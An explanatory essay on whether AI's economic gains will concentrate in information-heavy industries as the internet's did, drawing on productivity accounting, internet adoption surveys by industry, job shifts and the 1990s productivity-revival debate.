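# Will AI's Economic Impact Concentrate in Information-Heavy Industries, as the Internet's Did?

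## What does it mean for a technology's impact to be concentrated?

A technology's economic impact is concentrated when a small group of industries accounts for most of the gains, and broad when many industries share them. By the usual account, computers and the internet had a concentrated impact, transforming publishing, finance and software but changing construction, schools and hospitals little. Artificial intelligence (AI) also works largely with text, code, images and other information, so its impact might be concentrated in the same industries.

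How widely a technology raises productivity affects living standards. Productivity growth sets the "speed limit" on how fast they can rise, as the economist Chad Syverson puts it in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). During the computer boom, Stiroh gave two reasons to care about how widespread that growth is as well as how fast, in *Investing in Information Technology*, a 2001 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Gains from a single sector are vulnerable to a slowdown in that sector, while widespread gains are more likely to last. Narrow gains may also leave most of the new income in a few industries, which affects where jobs will be and what people should train for.

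How concentrated AI's impact will be also depends on what kind of technology it is. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to further inventions. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts this with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Steam power, electricity and computing are all general-purpose technologies, and Kishtainy thinks AI probably is too. But a general-purpose technology may still help some industries more, or sooner, than others.

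### Measuring productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked (or per worker, where a source counts it that way). It can rise because firms give their staff more equipment, software and buildings per hour of work, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because firms get more out of what they already have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate that second kind of improvement: it is output relative to all measured inputs together, including labour and capital. The Chicago Fed's *Quarterly Industry-Level Labor Productivity Data for the U.S* (2025) splits labour productivity for the business sector like this:

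growth in labour productivity = TFP growth + α × growth in capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth in labour quality

Here α is roughly the share of income that goes to capital owners, and labour quality reflects things like workers' education and experience.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives a recent example. Output of private nonfarm businesses grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%, or 1.7% combined when weighted by their importance. Subtracting that from output growth leaves TFP growth of 0.8% (the figures are rounded). Because TFP is calculated by subtraction and not observed directly, it also includes any errors in measuring output or inputs.

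An industry's productivity growth can look very different depending on the measure. In the US information sector, labour productivity rose 5.3% in 2024, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). More capital per hour contributed 3.1 percentage points of that and bought-in services another 1.2, while total factor productivity (TFP) contributed only 0.8. AI may well produce more gaps between labour productivity growth and TFP growth. New data centres add to the capital stock and so could raise labour productivity, but their effect on TFP is uncertain, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog (2026). That effect depends on whether output rises by more than capital does.

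### From one industry to the whole economy

An industry's growth contribution is the part of economy-wide productivity growth that is due to it:

growth contribution = industry's share of value added × its labour productivity growth

An industry's value added is its sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. An industry with 5% of the economy's value added and productivity growth of 10% a year adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points to the economy's annual productivity growth. An industry with 18% of value added and growth of 0.5% adds 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 points. The small industry contributes more than five times as much, although most people work and shop in places more like the large one.

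The same multiplication explains how a revolutionary technology can be barely visible in the totals. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. Steam-powered sectors were at first too small a part of the economy for their progress to move the average.

Two complications are worth knowing about. Contributions of this kind do not add up exactly to economy-wide growth, because work and spending also move between industries. If hours shift towards industries with low value added per hour, the average falls even when every industry is improving. The Chicago Fed put that drag at about 0.2 points a year in the United States before 2020. (The Baumol effect, a separate drag, comes from the growing weight of slow-improving industries.)

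The other complication is that economists weight an industry's TFP growth differently, by its total sales divided by the value added of the whole economy. These "Domar weights" sum to more than one because they include sales between firms. Economists include those sales deliberately, because a better chip lowers costs for the computer maker and then for whoever buys the computers, and the larger weight captures both effects. In the Chicago Fed's *Concentrated Growth* (2025), the American information technology (IT) sector has a Domar weight of about 0.14 and TFP growth of 2.9% a year, so it contributed about 0.43 percentage points a year between 1988 and 2023. That was roughly 45% of TFP growth in US private business, from a sector with about 8% of value added.

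### Which industries are information-heavy?

An information-heavy industry is one whose work is mainly producing, processing or passing on information, such as software, publishing, finance and professional services. US statistics have no category of that name, and the nearest substitutes differ a lot.

The official information sector covers only publishing, film and sound, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. IT-producing industries make computers, chips, communications equipment or software, so they include some manufacturers. The BLS leaves software publishers out of its "information and communications technology" sector, while the Chicago Fed counts them in. Knowledge-intensive services include banks, insurers, law firms and consultancies.

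IT-using industries invest heavily in IT but do not make it. Stiroh put an industry in this group if IT made up more than 3.8% of its capital stock in 1995, the median that year. By 1999, IT made up 23.5% of the capital stock in legal services and 20.7% in wholesale trade. A plumbing wholesaler therefore counts as IT-using, though few people would call its business information-heavy.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes growth contributions for 63 industries from 1997 to 2024 (BEA, 2026). Summing them under different definitions gives very different results.

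| Definition | Industries included | Points of yearly output growth (total 2.33) | Points of yearly TFP growth (total 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information sector | Publishing (with software), film and sound, broadcasting and telecommunications, data processing | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| IT producers, broadly drawn | Computers and electronics, publishing (with software), broadcasting and telecommunications, data processing, computer systems design | 0.59 | 0.35 |
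| Knowledge-intensive services | Finance, insurance, legal and miscellaneous professional services | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Information-heavy industries | Official information sector, finance, insurance, all professional services including computer systems design | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Information-heavy industries produced more than half of American TFP growth if they are defined as IT producers, but none of it if they are defined as knowledge services. Nearly half of the difference comes from computer and electronics manufacturing, the most productive part of the internet economy, which people leave out when they picture that economy as work done at screens. The industry makes up about 1.5% of value added but contributed 0.169 points of TFP growth, over a quarter of the national total.

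The slightly negative figure for knowledge services may be too high or too low, because the output of a bank or a law firm is hard to count. Stiroh warned that some large productivity gains in finance in the 1990s might be an artefact of the method.

### Adoption, productivity, jobs and size

"Impact" can refer to at least four outcomes: how many firms or workers in an industry use a technology (adoption), how much more they produce per hour or per unit of input (productivity), how many people the industry employs, and the industry's share of the economy. Evidence about one of these outcomes does not necessarily apply to the others.

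A sector's productivity can grow rapidly while its share of value added rises only slightly, as happened in the American IT sector. According to the Chicago Fed, the sector's real value added grew about 24-fold between 1988 and 2023, while the price of a unit of that value added fell by almost 70%. Its value added in dollars therefore grew about sevenfold, compared with about sixfold for private business as a whole, and its share of value added rose from 7.6% to 8.8%.

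Jobs can move in the opposite direction from output. In BEA's accounts, labour input in computers and electronics shrank over 1997–2024 while the industry's output grew strongly. Hospitals and nursing homes added many workers but had almost no TFP growth. Heavy adoption of a technology doesn't guarantee productivity growth either. Legal services were already among the most computer-intensive industries in 1999, yet their measured contribution to TFP growth was negative.

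### Makers, users and customers

Falling prices also raise the question of who gains. An industry can make a technology, use it, or buy from industries that do. Much of the benefit from IT went to the sector's customers, who got far more computing for each dollar.

Kishtainy retells an older case from Friedrich Engels. In the 18th century, the spinning jenny made yarn cheaper, which made cloth cheaper, so people bought more of it. Weavers' wages rose before their own work had changed, though power looms later ruined them. Looking only at where the new machines were used would have missed the weavers' gains.

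Something similar may be happening with AI. According to BEA's *AI's Relationship With Costs and Prices*, if AI lets a firm spend less on other inputs, and the firm faces competition, it will probably pass the saving on to consumers or other businesses. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, found that industries that use AI more intensively tend to charge lower prices. This is only an association, and an indirect one. The US national accounts have no line for AI, so the economists have to infer its effects from differences between industries, as they note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026).

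Using a technology can also enrich one firm without making the economy more productive. Sceptics in Stiroh's day pointed to online booksellers taking business from traditional shops. If the same books reach the same readers at the same cost, the technology has mostly just shifted market share between firms.

### Yeast and mushrooms

In 1998 the economist Arnold Harberger told the American Economic Association that economic growth could be like yeast or like mushrooms. Yeast makes bread rise evenly, as growth might if it came from something that helps everyone, such as a growing stock of knowledge. Mushrooms pop up "almost overnight" in places nobody predicted. According to the Conversable Economist (2016), Harberger thought growth was more like mushrooms and traced it to "1001 different causes" in particular industries and firms.

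According to Wirkierman (2014), in *Yeasty vs. mushroom-like patterns of hyper-integrated productivity growth*, Harberger expected a modest fraction of industries in a mushroom economy to account for the whole net gain in productivity, with gains and losses among the rest canceling out. He also expected the losers to have a large effect on the total, and the leaders of one period seldom to lead in the next.

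Harberger's test was a curve. Rank industries from fastest to slowest productivity growth, work out each one's contribution, and plot the running total against the share of the economy covered so far. Here are two invented economies, each with four industries and total growth of 2%:

| Industry | Share of value added | Even economy: growth | Even economy: running total | Uneven economy: growth | Uneven economy: running total |
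|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 3% | 0.3 | 16% | 1.6 |
| Finance | 20% | 2.5% | 0.8 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Retail | 30% | 2% | 1.4 | 1% | 2.5 |
| Health care | 40% | 1.5% | 2.0 | −1.25% | 2.0 |

In the even economy, the curve stays close to a straight line from 0 to 2. In the uneven one, it rises to 1.6 within the first tenth of the economy, peaks at 2.5, and falls back to 2 as health care subtracts half a point. The totals are identical, so a reader who saw only the headline figure could not tell the two economies apart.

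Inklaar and Timmer (2007), in *Of Yeast and Mushrooms*, introduced summary numbers for such curves. One is the share of the economy with positive contributions, which is 100% in the even case and 60% in the uneven one. Another is curvature, the area between the curve and the straight line divided by the total area under the curve. Curvature is zero if all industries grow at the same rate, and is about 0.12 in the even case and 0.52 in the uneven one. Some economists rank industries from lowest to highest instead, so that the curve sags before it climbs. The Kansas City Fed has drawn such a curve for the years since generative AI came into wide use.

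The curve does not show why growth is broad or concentrated. *Yeast vs. Mushrooms* (Napoletano, Roventini and Sapio, 2004) explains that Harberger thought broad spillovers would have spread the gains more evenly, so he took concentrated gains as evidence that such spillovers were weak. But gains can also be broad because many unrelated improvements happen to occur across industries at the same time. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) found broad gains across American industries for most of 1899–1941, which looks like yeast. Yet electricity, the obvious common cause, explained only 28% of manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s, and the leading industries kept changing. The paper concluded that the gains were probably mushrooms, and warned governments against trying to pick the next winners.

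A general-purpose technology can produce both patterns at once. Bakker and colleagues cite estimates that in the United States in 1995–2004, TFP growth in industries making computers and communications equipment added 0.72 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and investment in that equipment added 0.78. Few industries made the equipment but many bought it, so a TFP curve for those years would look like mushrooms and a labour productivity curve more like yeast. Inklaar and Timmer found a similar split in seven rich countries between 1987 and 2003, where investment in IT and other capital was spread fairly evenly across industries but TFP growth was not.

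## How unevenly did computers and the internet spread across industries and jobs?

By the end of 2000, nearly nine in ten large American workplaces used email or the web, but only about one in eight had used the internet to change how they did business, according to survey data analysed in *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002). Basic use had spread almost everywhere, but using the internet to change the business was two or three times as common in publishing, finance and corporate head offices as in construction and health care.

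### Basic and business-changing use

The survey came from Harte Hanks, a market research firm that interviewed businesses about their technology and sold the answers to the marketing departments of technology companies. Forman and his co-authors used interviews with 86,879 private workplaces with at least 100 employees, conducted between mid-1998 and the end of 2000. They weighted the sample to match all American workplaces of that size, which employed about two-thirds of the workforce, and adjusted the older answers to reflect the second half of 2000.

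"Participation" meant basic use of the internet for email, browsing and passive sharing of documents. "Enhancement" meant using the internet to change internal operations or offer new services. A workplace counted as an enhancer if it had committed to at least two projects from a list that included internet-based purchasing, customer service, technical support and enterprise resource planning (software that ties together a company's accounts, stock and orders). The participation rate was 88.6%. The enhancement rate was 12.6%, or 23.2% if workplaces that were only experimenting with enhancement are included.

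| Industry | Basic use | Business-changing use |
|---|---|---|
| Company headquarters and holding companies | 97.2% | 27.9% |
| Media, telecommunications and data processing | 99.1% | 26.8% |
| Utilities | 99.0% | 21.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 97.8% | 19.9% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| Wholesale trade | 95.8% | 17.2% |
| Manufacturing of metals, machinery, electronics and vehicles | 97.8% | 15.7% |
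| Health care and social assistance | 94.1% | 9.8% |
| Construction | 95.9% | 9.4% |
| All industries | 88.6% | 12.6% |

Construction was three percentage points behind media in basic internet use, but media's rate of business-changing use was nearly three times construction's. The familiar story about which industries the internet transformed therefore has some support, but only if "using the internet" means more than having it. Even in media, almost three-quarters of large workplaces were not using the internet in business-changing ways by 2000.

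The ranking also only partly fits the idea that information-heavy industries led. Utilities ranked slightly above finance, and car dealers, at 20.5%, were level with banks and other lenders. Retailing as a whole came near the bottom, but its rates ranged from 4.3% for petrol stations and 4.6% for food shops to 25.6% for electronics shops, a wider gap than the one between media and construction. Shops also account for most of the shortfall in basic use. Only 69% of general merchandise stores had it, although Forman and colleagues thought this figure was too low because some chains' answers were missing.

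The survey sample poorly covers schools and hospitals, two of the industries that people most often describe as untouched. It left out government and nonprofit workplaces, so the figure for education (6.2% for business-changing use) rests on just 12 establishments and is close to worthless. Forman and his co-authors noted that practically every American educational institution already had basic access. The hospital sample is much larger, at 4,406, but includes only commercial hospitals. The survey also left out small firms, which rarely made the larger investments, so the rates for all businesses were probably lower.

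### Co-invention

One kind of use spread to almost everyone in under a decade, while the other reached an eighth of workplaces. The usual explanation is that they required different amounts of co-invention, the changes to processes, skills and organisation that a firm must make before it benefits from a new technology. Email needs very little, because once a firm buys a connection, staff can write messages much as they used to write memos. A wholesaler that wants to take orders online has to connect its website to its stock records, agree with suppliers on how to exchange data, keep the system secure, and decide what its sales staff will now do. Most of this work is specific to the firm, so the wholesaler cannot simply buy a finished solution.

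Insurers integrated with their agents adopted the internet faster than other insurers, according to research cited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. An insurer that pays for a website to attract customers may send them to independent agents, who can then sell them a competitor's policy. Insurers that used independent agents therefore had to redesign their arrangements with those agents as well as their software.

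Hospitals' savings from electronic medical records varied with their size and location. According to research by Dranove and co-authors, summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, large hospitals and those in cities with many health-IT workers were more likely to cut costs by adopting the systems, though even they waited several years for the savings. Hospitals without many such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and saw little benefit.

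Outside help is easier to find in big cities, and firms there were more likely to adopt the harder uses of the internet. *City or Country* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2004) found that the rate of business-changing use was nearly 40% higher in large metropolitan areas than in rural ones. Much of that gap came from the mix of industries in each place. Among workplaces of the same size and industry, the rate in medium-sized and large metropolitan areas was only 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher than in rural areas, against an average adoption rate of 12.6%. For basic use, city workplaces were 0.5% to 1% less likely to adopt than similar rural ones.

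That reversal suggests that cost is not the whole explanation. Agrawal and colleagues argue that economists have paid too little attention to the benefits of each technology, which differ between users. A remote business gains more from cheap communication with the outside world than one surrounded by its customers. They point out that rural workplaces were more likely to adopt basic tools for communicating with other establishments, while city workplaces led in complex systems used inside the establishment. Benefits may also differ across industries. A builder may have held back because adapting the internet to its work was expensive, or because it had less to gain. Adoption rates don't show which reason applied, but the difference matters because adaptation costs can fall as suppliers learn to sell ready-made versions, whereas a lack of useful applications may last until the technology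 itself changes.

### The same leaders as before

The internet mostly followed the path of earlier computers. Forman and colleagues compared their ranking with the historian James Cortada's list of leading computer users from the late 1970s and early 1980s, which included banking, insurance, utilities, telephone companies, printing and publishing, electronics, steel and railways. Those industries were still medium to high adopters in 2000, and most of the old laggards still lagged. The main exceptions moved goods around. Wholesale trade and water transport had been low users of computers, and both had become heavy users of the business-changing internet. In the published version of the study, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2003), in *Which Industries Use the Internet?*, explain the rise of water transport and warehousing by the importance of logistics in those industries. (Water transport's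 rate of 23.6% comes from only 40 workplaces, so its exact rank means little.)

Spending on computers was also uneven. The average workplace in the 2000 survey had 0.37 personal computers per employee, but the figure ranged from zero at a nursing home in Mobile, Alabama, to nearly 27 at a university research centre in Massachusetts. An industry's computer spending was loosely related to its internet use. When the economists ranked 43 industries by investment in computers and communications and again by business-changing internet use, the correlation between the rankings was 0.34, where 1 would mean identical orders.

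Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth found that the most IT-intensive American industries were mostly services, according to *Industry-Level Effects of Information Technology Use on Overall Productivity*, a 2003 chapter by Dumagan, Gill and Ingram for the US Commerce Department.

### Electricity in the factory

Electrification, by contrast, changed physical production itself, and it took much longer. The economic historian Paul David described this in 1990, when many economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. At first, owners often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order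 of the work, use a lighter single-storey building, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half, about 40 years after the first stations opened. Owners had good reason to wait, because a working steam-driven factory was worth keeping until it wore out. Agrawal and colleagues use David's history of electrification as an early case of co-invention, since the new power did little for aggregate productivity until manufacturers had reorganised around it.

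Basic internet use reached almost every large workplace within about five years of the web's commercial take-off in 1995. But it is fairer to compare the electric motor with internet use that changed how businesses operated, which in 2000 had about as far left to spread as the motor did in the first decade of the 20th century. An industry's position in 2000 is therefore weak evidence of where it would end up.

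### Computers and routine work

Adoption rates don't show who does the work afterwards. In the most influential account of this, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that the effect of computers depends more on the tasks in a job than on its industry or the education it needs. Computers, at least those of that era, could do a task only if a programmer could write down the rules for it. The economists called such tasks "routine", though they may take skill. Bookkeeping, calculating a payroll, handling a standard customer request and repetitive assembly are all routine in this sense.

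Computers could not replace workers in two very different kinds of work. One is abstract work, such as diagnosing a patient, writing a legal argument or managing people, which computers make more productive by supplying information cheaply. The other is manual work that requires adapting to the surroundings, such as cleaning a building or driving a truck, which computers could not help with much either. The theory therefore predicts that computers will reduce employment in mid-level office jobs and on assembly lines, raise demand for professionals, and have little effect on cleaners and drivers for now.

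Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that these changes in tasks could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which counts of jobs by occupation don't capture. Secretaries, for example, did different work in 1998 than in 1970.

Wolff (2002), in *Computerization and Structural Change*, studied 44 American industries between 1970 and 1990 and found that those investing more in computers per worker had larger changes in their mix of occupations. At least part of the change in occupations therefore predates the commercial internet.

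Dumagan and colleagues ranked 55 industries by IT equipment per worker and split them into two groups with equal output. Between 1989 and 2001, employment grew 1.3% a year in the IT-intensive group and 2.0% in the other. The IT-intensive industries added workers slightly faster during the 1995–2000 boom, but in the 2001 recession they cut 2.7% of their jobs while employment in the other group grew 0.4%. Office and administrative staff accounted for 24% of the jobs eliminated in wholesaling and 27% in business services, which fits the routine-task account. But managers, whose work few economists would call routine, made up another 18% in wholesaling. Some of these jobs also went to outside contractors or abroad, and the recession makes it hard to isolate the effect of IT.

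### Four groups of workers

The figures for particular occupations are more dramatic. The numbers for travel agents, newspapers and software developers come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and those for telephone operators come from an essay on creative destruction by W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm. All the figures in this table are rounded and cover the United States.

| Group | Earlier employment | Later employment | Change |
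|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 421,000 (1970) | 156,000 (about 2000) | −63% |
| Travel agents | 124,000 (2000) | 65,000 (2014) | −48% |
| Newspaper publishing, all staff | 458,000 (1990) | 183,000 (2016) | −60% |
| Software developers | 640,000 (2000) | 1.3 million (2018) | +103% |

Telephone operators fit the theory best. Connecting a call follows fixed rules, and automatic switching equipment took over the job while the number of long-distance calls rose about tenfold. Most of this happened before the web existed, so the internet caused little of it.

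Travel agents are the standard example of a job lost to the internet. Looking up fares and issuing tickets is routine work, and websites let customers do it themselves. Airlines also began cutting agents' commissions in the mid-1990s. Websites made the cuts easier, but the cuts also reduced what agents earned from customers who still used them. About half of the jobs survived, probably because planning a complicated trip takes more judgement than booking a flight.

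The routine-task account does not explain the loss of newspaper jobs well. Computers took over typesetting, but no program of the period could report on a council meeting. Reporters lost their jobs because newspapers lost the advertising that paid for them, especially classifieds, as buyers and sellers moved to websites. In the same period, employment in internet publishing and broadcasting rose from about 30,000 to nearly 198,000. This replaced a little over 60% of the jobs lost in newspapers, though the new jobs often involved different work in different places. An information-heavy industry can thus be transformed by shrinking, and a measure of which tasks a machine can do would not have predicted that outcome for newspapers.

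The number of software developers roughly doubled. Official job titles changed over the period, so some of that growth may be people who would earlier have been counted as computer programmers.

### Skilled workers and large cities

These figures don't show whether the internet caused the changes, because firms that adopt it may differ from other firms in many ways, such as having better managers. A public programme to extend broadband in Norway created something close to an experiment. Its funding was limited, so access points reached different areas at different times, for reasons that had little to do with the firms there. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used this staggered rollout to compare firms that could get broadband early with similar firms that had to wait.

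They found that broadband improved the wages, job prospects and productivity of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. They also found suggestive evidence for the explanation Autor, Levy and Murnane would give, that broadband helped skilled staff with abstract tasks and replaced unskilled staff in routine ones. This is the best evidence in this section that the internet itself, and not just the kind of firm that adopts it, shifted demand between groups of workers. The split between skilled and unskilled workers also cuts across industries, so a factory with many engineers could gain while the clerks in a bank lost.

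In the United States, the gains were uneven between places. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, found that business-changing internet use was associated with substantial wage growth in only 6% of counties. In a 2009 working paper of the same title, they combined the Harte Hanks survey with average wages in 2,743 counties to test whether wages grew faster between 1995 and 2000 where more workplaces had adopted these uses.

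Across all counties, advanced internet use was only weakly related to wage growth. A county with average adoption (8.9% of workplaces) had wage growth only about a quarter of a percentage point higher over five years than a county with none. The exceptions were 163 counties that each had more than 150,000 people and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in IT-intensive industries. Wages there grew by 28.6% on average. By the statistical model's estimate, advanced internet use accounted for 6.5 points of that growth, compared with only 0.21 points of the 20.5% growth in the other counties.

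The gains from adopting the internet appeared in counties that had skilled workers, large populations, high incomes and IT-intensive firms all at once. Counties that were in the top quarter only for IT-intensive industry had no clear extra gain. Neither basic internet access nor the number of computers per employee had a significant relationship with wages.

The internet may not have caused the wage growth, since those 163 counties were already prosperous and the late 1990s were good years for prosperous places. But Forman and colleagues found that the strong link between adoption and growth began in 1996, just after the internet became a commercial technology. If adoption merely marked places that were already pulling ahead, the link should have appeared earlier too. They also controlled for migration, education and many other local conditions, and still called the evidence suggestive. I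 agree, and would add that a stock-market boom in technology companies began at around the same time.

Why the payoff stayed in so few places is also unsettled. *The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, a short account by the same three economists in Communications of the ACM, offers three explanations: big cities had better communications infrastructure and firms able to make large investments, the technology raised only skilled workers' wages, and cities had more of the specialised programmers that adopters needed. The economists think each explains part of the pattern, but they could not separate the three with their data.

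Since 1980, wages have grown faster in large American cities than elsewhere. Fabian Eckert, Sharat Ganapati and Conor Walsh trace most of that difference to skilled business services, which spend heavily on IT per worker and cluster in big cities. In their model, the falling price of IT explains most of the cities' faster growth, because the firms that used the most IT gained the most, as did the cities where they already were. On this account, the geographic concentration largely reflects concentration by industry.

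### Physical businesses that the internet changed

Some physical industries also changed a great deal, often after 2000. Online sales rose from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 16% in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. Retailers still had to store and deliver the goods, so work moved from shop floors to warehouses and vans. Retailing had already contributed heavily to the productivity revival of the late 1990s, when online sales were still tiny.

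Taxis are a more surprising case. In the 2000 survey, local passenger transport, the category that includes them, had one of the lowest rates of business-changing internet use, at 4.7%. Smartphones later gave drivers and passengers an easy way to find each other, and companies such as Uber built a business on it. Drivers could then spend less time looking for their next fare, although the trips themselves took as long as before.

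The economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger measured the difference in 2016. In Los Angeles, drivers for Uber's standard service had a passenger for about 64% of the miles they drove, compared with about 41% for taxi drivers. Cramer and Krueger suggested that better matching technology was one reason. They also pointed to Uber's larger scale, its flexible pricing and working hours, and taxi rules that in some cities stopped drivers from picking up passengers outside their own area.

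## Did the productivity gains of the internet years concentrate in information-heavy industries?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." His remark became known as the Solow paradox. Dedrick and colleagues (2003) noted that the first studies, in the 1980s, found no link between IT investment and productivity in firms, industries or the whole economy. Service industries used computers most heavily but had the slowest measured productivity growth, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

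Stiroh (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, reported that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.67% a year from 1995 to 2000, about twice the 1.35% rate of 1973–95. Economists agreed that the factories making computers and chips had become far more productive, but they disagreed for more than a decade about whether the businesses buying the computers had too, and whether the computers were the reason.

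### Gains in making computers

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University was the leading sceptic. In *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?* (1999), he found that productivity growth had risen from 1.13% a year in 1972–95 to 2.15% between late 1995 and early 1999, and he tried to explain the rise without attributing any of it to the businesses that used computers.

Part of the productivity gain came from better price indexes. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by prices. Improvements to the indexes in the 1990s lowered measured inflation, so the same sales counted as more output, and Gordon put this effect at 0.43 points. The economic boom also raised output per hour temporarily, because when demand rises quickly, firms get more work out of their existing staff before they hire. Computer manufacturing supplied the rest. The official price index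 for computers, which adjusts for improvements in speed and memory, was falling by 37% a year, so output rose very quickly in the statistics even when spending on computers stayed the same.

Outside durable-goods manufacturing (long-lasting goods such as cars, machinery and computers), productivity growth had risen by about 0.7 percentage points, and the price indexes and the boom accounted for all of it. Gordon concluded that productivity growth had not really accelerated in the 99% of the economy outside computer making. Nordhaus (2002) called this another paradox, following Solow's.

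Gordon (2000), in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, repeated the exercise with nine more months of data. Productivity growth had risen by 1.35 percentage points by then. Gordon attributed 0.54 points to the boom and 0.19 to price measurement and a better-qualified workforce. Investment in computers across the economy added 0.33. Faster TFP growth among the makers of computers and their chips added the remaining 0.29, leaving no contribution from TFP growth in the rest of the economy.

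In the 88% of the economy outside durable manufacturing, growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 percentage points after Gordon's adjustments, less than the extra computers alone should have produced. Yet trade, finance, real estate and other services owned more than three-quarters of the country's computers. Either TFP growth in these industries had slowed for some other reason, or most of the new computers were earning almost no return.

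Gordon had several explanations for why the internet in particular had done so little. Some of the spending only shifted market share, as with the online booksellers in the first section. Online shops duplicated mail-order catalogues, which remained in use. Much of what people did online replaced television or a trip to the library, and some of them did it on their employer's time.

If Gordon was right, the productivity gains of the internet boom were highly concentrated in factories, while publishers, banks and law firms gained little productivity from the computers they had bought.

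### Comparing 61 industries

Gordon's method has two weaknesses. It requires an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown without the boom, which is hard to make during the boom. It also treats nearly nine-tenths of the economy as a single block, grouping stockbrokers with barbers. If productivity had risen only among the heaviest users of computers, the average for the block might barely have changed.

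Stiroh therefore looked at individual industries, using output per full-time worker in 61 of them. Productivity growth was faster in 1995–99 than in 1987–95 in 38 of the 61. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, gave these averages for ten broad sectors:

| Sector | Yearly growth, 1987–95 | Yearly growth, 1995–99 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods manufacturing | 3.97% | 6.47% | +2.50 |
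| Retail trade | 0.97% | 3.03% | +2.06 |
| Nondurable goods manufacturing | 1.48% | 3.31% | +1.84 |
| Wholesale trade | 3.23% | 4.22% | +0.98 |
| Services | 0.39% | 1.24% | +0.85 |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 2.33% | 2.88% | +0.54 |
| Construction | −0.87% | −0.76% | +0.11 |
| Transport and public utilities | 2.27% | 2.38% | +0.11 |
| Mining | 3.14% | 2.50% | −0.64 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 0.58% | −0.67% | −1.25 |

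Productivity in retailing accelerated nearly four times as much as in finance, insurance and real estate, which does not fit the view that the internet's gains concentrated in information-heavy industries. Construction does fit that view, since its productivity was falling before the internet and kept falling.

To test whether IT was connected to this, Stiroh split the 57 industries with capital data at the median by IT's share of their capital in 1995, before most of the revival. Productivity growth then rose by about 1.4 percentage points more in the IT-intensive half than in the other half, where it barely rose. Because the split used 1995 data, an industry's later success could not have put it in the IT-intensive group. But firms that expected to grow may have bought computers in advance, so the comparison does not fully establish that IT caused the faster growth.

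The size of the gap depends on how industries are ranked. Stiroh found a gap of 1.1 percentage points when he ranked them by IT relative to output, but only 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when he ranked them by IT per worker. The gap was also 1.1 points when he removed the two industries that make IT and two finance industries with extreme and doubtful figures, but a gap of that size could arise by chance about 15% of the time. A fair summary is a gap of about one percentage point, with a wide margin of error.

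Stiroh also added up each group's contribution to the acceleration. The two IT-producing industries contributed 0.16 points, the 26 IT-using industries 0.66, and the remaining 33 industries 0.08. The IT-related industries produced over 90% of the gain, but they also made up 70% of the economy, with IT users alone at 66%, so Stiroh could call the revival both widespread and linked to IT. Dividing each contribution by the group's size shows that productivity growth rose by nearly 4 points among IT producers, about 1 point among IT users and about 0.3 points elsewhere.

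Stiroh did not try to remove the effect of the boom. He argued that a boom should lift all industries, so it could explain his results only if it had somehow favoured the ones with the most computers. He also measured labour productivity, while Gordon's most pessimistic result concerned TFP. Both could therefore be partly right if IT users produced more per hour mainly because they had bought more equipment.

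Growth accounting cannot show whether computers were useful, because it calculates their contribution from their cost and quantity. The calculated contribution would be the same if firms never used them, and the waste would appear as lower TFP growth. Stiroh's comparison could at least have shown that computers had no effect.

### Shops, warehouses and stockbrokers

Neither approach shows what happened inside a business. McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001) tried to fill that gap with case studies, under an advisory committee chaired by Solow. It found that six of 59 sectors could explain nearly all of the rise in productivity growth: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing. Small gains and losses in the other 70% of the economy cancelled out. Those sectors accounted for 62% of the increase in IT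 intensity, yet their productivity grew only 0.3% a year.

McKinsey's result is compatible with Stiroh's finding that most industries sped up, because Stiroh counted industries while McKinsey added up their net contributions. As in Harberger's mushroom economy, a few sectors' contributions can equal the whole net gain even when most industries improve.

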